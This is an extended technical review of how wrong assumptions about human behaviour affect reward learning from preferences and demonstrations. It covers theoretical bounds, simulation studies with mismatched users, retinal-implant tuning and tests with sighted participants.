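Ordinary behaviour can also break the rule. Hong and colleagues give an example of a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from two inequalities. Because of the curvature, moving from the best-fitting θ̂ to the true θ* lowers the average log probability of the person's choices by at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ*)². This drop is at most the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's at θ*, because no model can fit the choices better than the real probabilities do.

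The ice cream example also shows how tight the bound is. Let θ be the utility of chocolate minus that of vanilla, with a logistic link function and a true value of 1. Suppose chocolate is first on the menu, which adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing it. The person then picks chocolate 77% of the time, whereas the model predicts 73% at θ = 1. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice distributions is 0.0037. Because the system's model doesn't include menu order, it infers θ = 1.2.

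The curvature here is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing chocolate. If the system restricts θ to values between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.26, not far above the actual 0.2. If the range is −5 to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound allows an error of up to 1.05, because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter.

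For two common biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself. One is myopia. A discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later, and a myopic person has a lower γ than the model assumes. The divergence is then at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound comes to 500, over 100,000 times the divergence in the ice-cream example. The bound does shrink as the bias shrinks, but it is far too loose for a designer to predict the error from it. The other bias is a false belief about what actions lead to, and its bound has a similar form.

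### Tests on grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether more natural biases cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their first tests used three small grids with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1 and lava worth nothing. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily, and the system had to infer the value of the goal. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

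They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others were still learning the game.

The researchers had ten people play a simplified version of the game and trained a neural network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then shifted the user model step by step from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, and the reward error fell as the model got closer to it.

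These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in some respects. Each had only one unknown number. The "human" was a network trained on ten people's pooled play, which may hide differences between them. The user model also moved straight towards the truth, which a real designer cannot arrange without already knowing it.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the person's behaviour best, but often many do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data.

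Suppose a system is used to infer why someone tends to skip the gym. Exercise takes effort today and may improve their health at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.9. One possible explanation is that exercise is slightly unpleasant and does no good, with a reward of −5 today and 0 later. Another is that it is dreadful today and wonderful later, with rewards of −905 and 1,000. A visit is worth −5 in both cases, since −905 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −5. Both explanations therefore predict the same behaviour, so no amount of observation can show which is correct.

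Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. At a discount factor of 0.9, skipping the gym is the better choice under both explanations. At 0.95, the better choice depends on which explanation is right. A visit is still worth −5 if exercise does no good, but it is worth 45 if exercise is very unpleasant today and very beneficial later.

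A cautious designer might choose the policy that does best under the worst reward compatible with the data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, for every policy, some compatible reward makes the worst-case objective diverge. The approach therefore only makes sense if the designer first limits the set of possible rewards.

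### What the standard user models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from three standard user models still leave the system with a usable reward, assuming unlimited data. They defined "usable" in two ways, as having the same best policies as the true reward or as ranking all policies in the same order.

| User model | Assumption about the person | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
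|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its long-run value | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Balances reward against keeping their behaviour random | A wrong weight on randomness |

With two actions, Boltzmann rationality gives the logistic curve. A wrong β does no harm because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the system only needs the best policies, the Boltzmann model can be much less accurate, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore goes too far, at least for best policies, when it says in its summary of this work that a wrong behaviour model "almost always produces incorrect reward functions".

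In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate required exact agreement, and supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would give a similar ranking of policies. Their 2024 paper shows that it might not. In that paper, they measure the distance between two rewards by removing differences that never affect the ranking, scaling both rewards to the same size and taking half the Euclidean distance between them. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the reverse ranking, and about 0.5 means that the rewards are roughly unrelated.

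Using this distance, Skalse and Abate give a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteeing that the learned reward is within ε of the true one, for the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. Whatever the person's true reward, they must behave as the model predicts for some reward within ε of it. Someone who is slightly mistaken about their goal but otherwise fits the model meets this condition.

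For any two different discount factors, however close, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. In the gym example, suppose the person's true discount factor is 0.95 and a visit is worth −5 to them. A system that assumes 0.9 may settle on rewards of −905 and 1,000, which favour going when discounted at 0.95. If the system assumes 0.949, rewards of −94,905 and 100,000 have the same effect. Wrong beliefs about what an action will probably lead to cause the same problem, because a huge reward for one outcome and a huge penalty for another may cancel at one probability but not at a slightly different one.

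Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous user model is safe against arbitrarily small changes in behaviour. In a choice between two options, a utility difference of 0.01 in favour of the first gives a 50.25% chance of choosing it. Changing the difference to −0.01 lowers that chance to 49.75% and reverses the ranking. Requiring every reward function to have a certain overall size does not prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gym visit with an effort of −0.905 and a later benefit of 1 is worth −0.005. If the effort is −0.895, the visit is worth 0.005. These rewards are much larger than 0.01, but the behaviour is almost identical in the two cases and the recommendations are opposite.

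### Why the two answers are compatible

Hong and colleagues' stability theorem does not cover the gym example. The example has two unknowns, effort and benefit, but behaviour depends only on their combined value. Raising the benefit by 100 and lowering the effort reward by 90 changes no probability, so the log-probability curve is flat in that direction, and there is no positive c and no single best θ.

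The two groups also measure error differently. Rewards of 0.005 and −0.005 for a visit are only 0.01 apart in Hong and colleagues' measure, but as far apart as possible in Skalse and Abate's. Multiplying every reward by 100 can produce a very large error in Hong and colleagues' measure but produces none in Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate's measure is more useful if the system will choose a policy, because scale doesn't affect that choice. However, it can give the maximum error when only a trivial preference is reversed.

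Skalse and Abate count a user model as unsafe if it fails for even one pair of rewards, whereas Hong and colleagues average over datasets for a single true reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer may know which rewards are likely. If the model is robust on a set that contains the true reward with 95% probability, and the system searches only within that set, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. Restricting the rewards can also remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only one step in the task carries any reward, no other reward can offset it, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

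Skalse and Abate criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a terrible result without knowing it. Their optimism is reasonable for a system with a few unknowns that the data determine well, such as the position of a landing pad. It is much less justified for a large neural network that could represent almost any reward, especially if the reward will be used somewhere new. In a later synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that with a correct user model, the ambiguity about the reward is harmless in the original environment, but the learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a different one.

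Newer theorems obtain guarantees by adding assumptions or by promising less:

- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a nearby reward explains the person's behaviour, much as in Skalse and Abate's condition. The learned reward then transfers as well as the person's own behaviour would, apart from an estimation error.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first fixes a normalisation that removes the ambiguity. Errors in the estimated policy then enter the reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ is 0.98, and by factors for how well the data cover the relevant situations.
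- *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the error in predicted behaviour to twice a measure of the misspecification, plus terms for estimation and optimisation error. The measure, a Rényi divergence, is stricter than KL divergence about actions that people take but the model considers very unlikely. Since the theorem concerns behaviour, the two explanations of the gym-goer would still count as equally good.

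### What carries over to duels

Hong and colleagues' stability bound applies directly to duels, because a duel, such as the ice-cream choice, is a one-step task with two actions. If the utility has several unknowns, the duels together must provide evidence about every one, or the curve will be flat in some direction. The instability theorem does not apply to duels, because it requires a continuous range of actions and a duel has only two.

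Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors and false beliefs about actions concern people who plan ahead, so they don't apply to a duel between two room temperatures or two finished chatbot replies. They could apply if people compare clips of a robot at work and the system assumes that people judge each clip by its discounted sum of rewards. The result about near-ties does apply to duels, but confusing two almost equally good options usually does the user little harm.

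*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses a weakness specific to duels. Suppose chatbot reply A beats a poor reply C in 99% of duels and reply B beats C in 98%, but nobody has compared A with B. The odds are 99 to 1 for A over C and 49 to 1 for B over C, so the Bradley-Terry model puts the odds of A over B at 99/49 and predicts that A beats B 67% of the time.

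Suppose training learns the 99% with a relative error of 1%. If the model learns 98.01%, its prediction for A over B falls to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli report 96% for this case, but their formula gives 99.5%.) The error that produces 98.01% corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.003. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach 0% or 100%, and that it affects every smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1, not just the logistic one. The cause is the flat end of the curve, which also weakened the ice-cream bound. Asking people to compare A with B directly would largely solve the problem.

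A wrong choice model can also reverse a comparison between groups of replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four replies in two groups. As in the heating-schedule example, people's preferences break the Bradley-Terry rule. Their choices between the groups favour one group in average log-odds, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards give that group the lower average. This proves that a reversal is possible, but it does not prove that a slight departure from the model is enough to cause one.

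*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for duels in which the system has an inexact model of how the situation evolves and cannot observe it fully. The resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the system's beliefs about the situation, so cutting that error to a quarter roughly halves the bias. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that nothing is guaranteed when the model of the environment is wrong, because the proof makes further assumptions. Like Hong and colleagues' bound, it requires enough curvature to single out one reward. It also adds a regularisation term, which typically penalises large parameters and would therefore count heavily against explanations like −905 and 1,000.

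## Simulation experiments with deliberately mismatched users

The theorems show that a small modelling error can be harmless or disastrous, but most of their bounds are too loose for a designer to predict how much harm a particular error will do. A designer can find out by building a simulated user who breaks one of the system's assumptions in a known way, then running the whole optimisation loop. The designer knows the simulated user's preferences exactly, which is impossible with a real person, and can therefore measure how far the result falls short of them.

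### Tuning a retinal implant

A retinal implant stimulates surviving cells in a blind person's eye through a grid of electrodes. Each active electrode makes the wearer see a spot of light, called a phosphene. Many phosphenes look like streaks, because the current also excites bundles of nerve fibres that run past the electrode, and the same current can look very different to two patients. Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, proposed a way to tune such an implant with duels and tested it on simulated patients. (Researchers have since tried it with real people.)

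The method starts with a forward model that takes the frequency, strength and pulse length of the current at each of 225 electrodes, or 675 numbers. It predicts one blob of light, called a phosphene, per electrode and adds the phosphenes up into an image. Thirteen parameters adapt the model to a patient. Three give the implant's position and rotation, and two locate the optic disc, where the nerve fibres leave the eye. Three more set the phosphenes' usual size, elongation and orientation, and the last five set how brightness, size and elongation change with the current. The researchers checked the model against thousands of drawings and ratings from implant users.

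The implant needs the reverse calculation, from the image a patient should see to the currents that will produce it. Granley and colleagues trained a neural network, the encoder, to do this. In each training step, the encoder received an image and a random set of the 13 parameters and proposed currents. The forward model predicted what a patient with those parameters would see, and training adjusted the encoder to bring that prediction closer to the intended image. The trained encoder works well when given the patient's 13 parameters, but these are unknown for a new patient.

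The duels search for values of the 13 parameters. In each duel, the encoder produces currents for the same handwritten digit using two settings of these parameters, and the patient picks the image they prefer. A Gaussian process estimates the utility of every setting. The acquisition rule then pairs the setting with the highest estimated utility with the one whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. The search is practical because it covers 13 numbers instead of 675.

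The simulated patients chose by comparing each image with the intended digit. Their answers followed the logistic curve, with the difference in utility set to (d₂ − d₁)/σ, where d₁ and d₂ are the errors of the two images and σ controls the response noise. Granley and colleagues set σ to 0.01 in the main experiment, so an image whose error was lower by 0.01 was chosen 73% of the time. They considered this cautious, because the better image was obvious to human observers when the errors differed by more than 0.01.

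Across 100 simulated patients, the tuned encoder ended with an average error of 0.071. The error was 0.05 with the true parameters and between 0.25 and 1.1 with guessed parameters, depending on how they were guessed. A separate digit-recognition network identified 92% of the tuned images, compared with 59% to 78% for guessed parameters and 95.5% for the true ones. Tuning improved the images for 99 of the 100 patients. Most of the gain came within about 75 duels, which would take a real patient less than 15 minutes at 10 seconds each.

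### Noisy answers and a wrong model of the eye

Granley and colleagues then repeated the search under worse conditions, using the same 25 simulated patients for each test. In one test they raised σ to make the answers noisier. They called a decision essentially random if the patient's chance of picking the first image lay between 35% and 65%. When 26%, 38% or 48% of duels fell in that range, the final images were about as good as with noiseless answers. When two thirds did, the result was only similar to, or slightly better than, that of the encoder with guessed parameters.

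The paper's abstract describes the method as "robust to noisy patient feedback", which is true up to the 48% level but not at two thirds.

Even a 65% preference carries some information, so the 48% doesn't mean that the patient answered at random in half of the duels. Many of the other answers were much more reliable. At the noise level that produced the 48%, an image whose error is lower by 0.05 wins 92% of the time, compared with 73% at the highest noise level. The noise was also convenient, because most mistakes occurred on close calls and the patient had no systematic habit, such as always picking the brighter image.

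In the remaining tests, the patient's eye no longer worked as the encoder assumed:

- **Stimulation thresholds.** The threshold is the current at which a patient sees a phosphene half the time. Thresholds have drifted by up to 300% over the years in an implant wearer, so Granley and colleagues multiplied each electrode's threshold by a random factor, between a quarter and four in the harshest condition. The final images were slightly worse than without the error but still better than with guessed parameters.
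- **Nerve-fibre paths.** The researchers moved the simulated fibres to the extremes of the range that anatomists have measured, which changes the direction of the streaks. This made little difference.
- **Unusual patients.** They drew the 13 parameters from outside the training range, by up to 50%. Tuning still beat guessing, but the images were worse than for ordinary patients. Letting the search itself leave the training range did not help much.

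The tuned encoder beat the encoder that had the patient's true parameters, both when the thresholds were wrong and when the patients were unusual. If a patient's electrodes need twice the expected current, for example, an encoder with the true parameters sends too little. A falsely low value for brightness makes it send more, and the patient prefers the result. The duels select parameters by how good the images look to the patient, whether or not the parameters are true. One brightness setting for the whole implant cannot correct 225 separate threshold errors, which probably explains why the images were still slightly worse than usual. Because tuning can favour false values, the tuned parameters should not be read as a measurement of the patient's eye.

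### One error measure with three jobs

The implant study's greatest weakness is that it used the same error measure to train the encoder, determine the simulated patients' choices and score the outcome. The measure combines the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images with the difference between the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them.

A real patient may care about something other than the measure, such as an unbroken outline or a comfortable brightness. The encoder would then produce images optimised for the wrong goal, and the patient could only choose among those images in the duels. This problem cannot arise in the simulation, because the simulated patients are built to agree with the measure. The digit-recognition score offers some protection because it comes from a different network, but it did not influence the simulated patients' preferences.

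Granley and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and cite earlier results suggesting that duels can cope when patients' preferences differ from the error measure used to design the stimuli, but they did not include such a patient in their own robustness tests. Their study therefore provides very little evidence about the effects of a wrong model of what the patient wants, although it provides a good deal about those of a wrong model of the eye.

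### Missing outcomes in assistive robots

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) did test wrong models of what people want. Its method is for devices such as exoskeletons, which support a person's movements. The person tries a new control setting and compares it with the previous one, while sensors measure outcomes such as the energy the person uses. From this the system learns a forward model, which predicts the outcomes of a setting, and a reward function, which predicts how much the person values those outcomes. The system learns the forward model afresh for each user, whereas the implant's designers fixed the form of theirs in advance from anatomy.

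By default, they drew both functions for each simulated user from the same family of smooth curves that the learner assumes. They then kept the learner as it was and drew users from three other families, with 30 users in each. After 1,000 comparisons the results were:

| Simulated users | Pairs predicted wrongly | Shortfall from the best setting (rewards run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the learner assumes | 6.9% | 0.063 |
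| Curves with rougher local variation | 6.8% | 0.050 |
| Sums of simple polynomials | 6.4% | 0.086 |
| Random neural networks | 7.7% | 0.081 |

Assuming the wrong family evidently did little harm, but this was an easy test. Park and Collins adjusted two of the new families in pilot runs and designed their checks to rule out large differences in difficulty. By one of those checks, the rougher curves and the neural networks were closer to straight lines than the matched users were. At the assumed two minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take a real person 33 hours, and the table doesn't show whether the wrong family matters after only an afternoon of comparisons.

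Leaving out an outcome that the user cares about sharply raised the share of pairs that the system predicted wrongly, whereas adding irrelevant outcomes raised it only modestly. This difference is expected in theory. Suppose two exoskeleton settings require the same energy and give the same walking speed, but one of them hurts the knee. If the system doesn't record knee pain, it must predict a 50% chance that the user will pick either setting, however often the user picks the painless one. If the system records an irrelevant outcome, it can still learn the right reward function by learning to ignore that outcome, though this takes extra comparisons. Park and Collins therefore advise designers to keep any outcome that could plausibly matter, but not to add measurements indiscriminately.

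A reward function of the wrong shape also limited prediction accuracy. When the function could only be a weighted sum of the outcomes, the prediction error levelled off above 10%, while the flexible version kept improving.

Other simulated users had bodies that gradually adapted to the device. The system handled this by giving older measurements less weight. It estimated a suitable rate from the data and performed almost as well as when it was given the true rate. But the simulated users adapted along an exponential curve, which is also the shape the system's weights assume. A person who suddenly finds a new way of walking in the third session would be a harder case.

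### Several sets of priorities in one user

In the exoskeleton study each user had one fixed reward function. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* instead assumes that each answer comes from one of several archetypes, or sets of priorities. The system must infer the archetypes and how common each one is. In one test, on the design of a plastics factory, the simulated decision maker answered from an economic perspective 40% of the time in the long run, an environmental one 35% and a health one 25%. The archetypes could represent one person in different moods or several people who share a decision.

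Assuming a single set of priorities was the damaging mistake. Final regret, the gap in average utility between the best possible design and the best one found, was 0.697 for an existing method that makes this assumption and 0.282 for the new method. The two methods also differ in how they estimate preferences and choose questions, so the archetypes may not account for all of the 60% reduction.

Getting the number of archetypes wrong mattered much less. With four true archetypes, assuming too few caused a small loss because the system merged similar ones. Assuming too many mainly slowed the search while the system learned to ignore the spare ones. When the user had only one set of priorities, the single-utility method did best, but the new method was still competitive.

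In the test mentioned earlier, the system assumes a Chebyshev utility but the user answers from a weighted sum. This mismatch made almost no difference to regret. That doesn't necessarily contradict Park and Collins, whose weighted-sum model stopped improving, because they counted wrong predictions over many pairs, including near-ties, whereas regret depends only on the best design found.

This result is also the weakest of the group. The main text reports five runs, but the supplement reports three. The paper gives two incompatible versions of the Chebyshev formula, one based on a design's worst objective and the other on its best, so it is unclear how much the model and the user differed.

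### Short-sighted people treated as careless ones

The worst results come from inverse reinforcement learning. Its usual user model, Boltzmann rationality (also called noisy rationality), treats people's mistakes as random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose mistakes were systematic. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their control over chance events, and others were too optimistic or too averse to losses.

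Their measure was the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the system assigns to the person's true reward function after watching them. Their basic test had 64 equally likely reward functions, so a system that learns nothing has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. Treating systematically biased people as noisily rational increased the loss so much that the system could do better by ignoring the person.

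Observing a person can make a system's estimate of their preferences less accurate. Suppose a person can walk to a small reward nearby or to a better one farther away. They plan only a few steps ahead, so they never consider the distant reward and always take the nearby one. The system starts with equal probability on two hypotheses, that the distant reward is worth 1 more than the nearby one (which is true) and that it is worth 1 less. If the system assumes the person compares both rewards using a logistic choice rule, each trip to the nearby reward is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the false hypothesis. After five trips, the system's probability for the true hypothesis has fallen from 50% to 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, and it keeps falling with each further trip.

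Chan and colleagues also found that even a rough idea of the user's bias helps a system infer rewards. In many cases, a system that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A system that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also inferred rewards better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This held when the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the system assumed a steep discount on future rewards, and in the reverse case.

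A system can learn more about what a person wants from a correct model of a biased person than from a correct model of a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a system with no information about the driver has a log loss of 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.383, because that driver merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them reduced the loss to 0.690.

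In later tests by Hong and colleagues (2022), small biases caused only small errors, which suggests that the worst cases are not typical. But Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorem on discount factors means that knowing the type of bias but not its strength gives no useful guarantee.

### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A system can also misread a choice because it is wrong about which options the user was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

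The researchers simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid with a goal and patches of lava. The person could choose only from certain routes, and the robot was wrong about which ones. The table gives the mean regret over 24 runs of each kind. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so a negative value means the mistake happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Mean regret |
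|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real ones missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some extra | 0.23 |
| No | Some real ones missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The first two values cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the person would pick the same route from either set. Whatever the robot loses by assuming set X when the truth is Y, it gains by assuming Y when the truth is X. The average regret is therefore zero when both situations are equally likely.

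The last row is so much worse because the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person has only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes that several other routes were available, all shorter and with less lava, so it infers that the person prefers long routes through lava. Such failures were rare. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, and the single worst run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the 2.06.

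Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since that makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But they acknowledge that the random choice of routes isn't realistic. When they instead simulated a plausible human habit, considering only routes that end at the goal, the robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret was 0.67.

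Duels largely avoid this problem because the system supplies both options. The problem can return if the person doesn't take in everything they are shown, like the hurried reader in Xing's example.

### Scripted teachers

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences usually replace the human with a scripted teacher, a program that compares two short clips of the robot's behaviour. The simplest, the oracle, always picks the clip with the higher total reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, added human-like faults to it. One teacher answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, another gives more weight to the end of a clip, and another reverses its answer at random with a fixed probability. Others skip questions or call two clips equal. *RIME* (2024) specifies that the last of these teachers calls two clips equal if their total rewards differ by less than a tenth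 of the robot's current average total for a clip of that length.

Repeating a comparison can correct for a simulated teacher's random errors, but not for a consistent bias. Suppose clip A earns a reward of 4 in its first half and 1 in its second, while clip B earns 1 and then 3. A has the higher total, 5 against 4. A teacher that reverses 10% of its answers at random still picks A in 90% of comparisons, so the majority answer is right. A teacher that gives the first half only half weight scores A at 3 and B at 3.5, so it picks B every time.

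Random reversals are not entirely innocent either. If people prefer one clip with probability p and reverse a share ε of their answers, the recorded preference is

(1 − 2ε) · p + ε

With ε = 0.1, a 99% preference becomes 89%. A Bradley-Terry fit to that pair would put the difference in reward at 2.1 instead of 4.6. The better clip still gets the higher reward, but the fit makes strong preferences look much weaker than they are.

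The effect of reversals depends on the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported that human annotators mislabelled 5–10% of comparisons. Adding errors at that rate to synthetic answers had a minor effect in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers concluded that random mistakes explained only part of the gap between human and synthetic annotators.

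More recent work found that methods can perform better or worse with scripted teachers than with people. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), existing methods did better with scripted teachers on some easy tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one combination of methods did much worse with scripted teachers than with people. A designer therefore cannot correct for the difference just by subtracting a safety margin from the simulated result. Which of two methods performs better may also change when people replace the script.

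Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users with different priorities, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. Their method sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group. It generally satisfied users better than a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. This largely held when the *B-Pref* faults changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

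This supports the archetype study's finding that a handful of groups can be a good compromise. However, it is a milder test of mismatched users than one might expect from the 28% figure. Kim and colleagues drew a fault at random for every label, so a user might overweight the end of one clip and make a random mistake on the next. The resulting errors are scattered, much like noise, whereas a user who overweighted the end of every clip would bias the reward consistently in one direction.

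### What makes a mismatch severe

The size of a mismatch is a poor guide to the harm it does. Thresholds wrong by a factor of four barely degraded the implant's images, while one missing outcome could ruin the predictions about an exoskeleton user. The harm depends on whether the system can explain the person's answers in some other way that still leads to good options. The implant could compensate with its 13 parameters, and a surplus archetype could lose its influence. But a noisily rational model can account for a short planning horizon, or for an option the person never noticed, only by inferring a wrong reward.

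This ranking is provisional because the studies differ in more than the mismatch. Most of the mild results come from systems that only had to find a good setting, while most of the severe ones come from systems that had to recover a person's reward function, often from demonstrations in a small grid. The difference in task may therefore explain part of the contrast. The obvious way to check would be to test the implant on a simulated patient with a consistent bias, which none of these studies did.

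More fundamentally, these experiments test only the errors their designers thought of. Granley and colleagues sensibly varied the thresholds, because clinicians had recorded them drifting, and the nerve paths, because anatomists had measured how much they differ. But none of the 25 simulated patients tired, changed their mind about what makes a good image, or saw a phosphene fade while looking at it.

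## Experiments and field use with real people: devices and design tools

Granley and colleagues' simulated patients judged every image by the same error measure used to train the encoder. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had 17 sighted students judge the images instead. The forward model still simulated the vision, by drawing on a monitor what an implant wearer should see. Each student received a random set of the 13 patient parameters and so saw what a simulated patient with those parameters would see.

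### Sighted people in place of simulated patients

In each duel, the student saw two versions of a digit side by side and picked the one that better matched the target. The researchers gave the target only in words, such as "number eight", so that the students would rely on their own mental picture. A monitor can't reproduce painfully bright light, so each image came with a brightness number. The students learned beforehand that 2 was ideal and 10 was extremely bright.

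After 60 duels of tuning, another 39 compared the tuned encoder with two alternatives. The first was the naive encoder traditionally used in implants, which shrinks the picture to the size of the electrode grid and converts each pixel's brightness directly into current. The second was the same deep encoder with average parameter values instead of tuned ones.

The students went through three conditions. In the main one, the encoder's assumptions about the eye were correct except for the unknown parameters. In the second, its assumed stimulation thresholds were wrong by up to 300%. In the third, the parameters lay outside the encoder's training range.

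| Condition | Students who favoured the tuned encoder | Mean log-odds against the naive encoder | Equivalent share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 16 of 17 | 6.70 | 99.9% |
| Wrong thresholds | 17 of 17 | 4.57 | 99.0% |
| Unusual parameters | 14 of 17 | 1.95 | 88% |

(Schoinas and colleagues write the log-odds as negative numbers, with lower values meaning a stronger preference for the tuned encoder.) The percentages come from a statistical model, and 39 duels are too few to demonstrate a 99.9% preference, so the difference between the first two rows deserves little weight.

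The tuned encoder also beat the deep encoder with average parameters in all three conditions. This is stronger evidence for tuning than the win over the naive encoder, which often produced unrecognisable shapes. The paper reports how strongly, on average, participants preferred the tuned encoder only for the comparison with the naive one. Tuning helped most when the borrowed eye produced large, streaky phosphenes, and least when the images were already fairly clear.

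The simulations had correctly predicted that tuning would still work when the thresholds were wrong, and that it would still help unusual patients, though less.

The simulations were a poor guide to the image error. With simulated patients, tuning had brought the error down to 0.07. With the students, it fell during the search but levelled off at 0.27 in the main condition and at a similar level in the other two. The comparison is a little loose because the simulated study's measure also took account of image features, although Schoinas and colleagues call both figures mean squared error. The students also answered only 60 duels, while the simulated patients had needed about 75 for most of their gain.

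Even so, 0.27 is surprisingly high, since the best encoder with guessed parameters scored 0.25 in the simulations. If the two studies' numbers are comparable, the students' final images were no more accurate than that encoder's, yet the students preferred them to images from an encoder with guessed parameters.

### Agreement no better than a coin toss

Schoinas and colleagues also worked out which image the simulated user would have picked in each duel. In all three conditions, the students made the same choice about 50% of the time, so the simulated user predicted individual choices no better than chance.

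Even a perfect model of a person would predict less than 100% of their choices correctly, because people answer near-ties almost at random. Repeating some duels would have shown how consistently the students chose, but Schoinas and colleagues report no repeats, so the maximum achievable accuracy can only be estimated roughly.

If about half the duels were near-ties, as in one of Granley and colleagues' noisier simulations, a perfect model that always predicted the more likely choice would be right in about 70% of duels. In a near-tie, the person has a 35–65% chance of picking the first image, so the model would be right in 50–65% of near-ties and 65–100% of other duels. The midpoints of these ranges, 57.5% and 82.5%, average to 70%. If the model instead answered at random with the correct probabilities, as Granley and colleagues' simulated patients did, its answers would match the person's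 in about 61% of duels. So the estimated ceiling is between 60% and 70%.

The observed 50% is well below that. With 1,020 duels in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Near-ties could explain it only if almost every duel was a near-tie, but then the system could have learned almost nothing from the students, and the tuned encoder should not have beaten the untuned one.

The students more likely judged by another criterion. The simulated user compared each image with one handwritten digit, which the students never saw. Someone who imagines an upright eight with two clear loops may well reject a faithful copy of a slanted, squashed one. The students also had the brightness numbers, and some may have preferred a bright but blurry image to a dim but accurate one. Schoinas and colleagues likewise conclude that people were not strictly minimising pixel error.

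The error fell even though the students' choices seemed unrelated to it, perhaps because the two criteria agree about images that are plainly broken. Suppose one duel in ten contained such an image and everyone rejected it, while in the other nine the choices matched the error measure half the time, by chance. Overall agreement would be only 55%, but the clear cases could still steer the search away from the worst settings.

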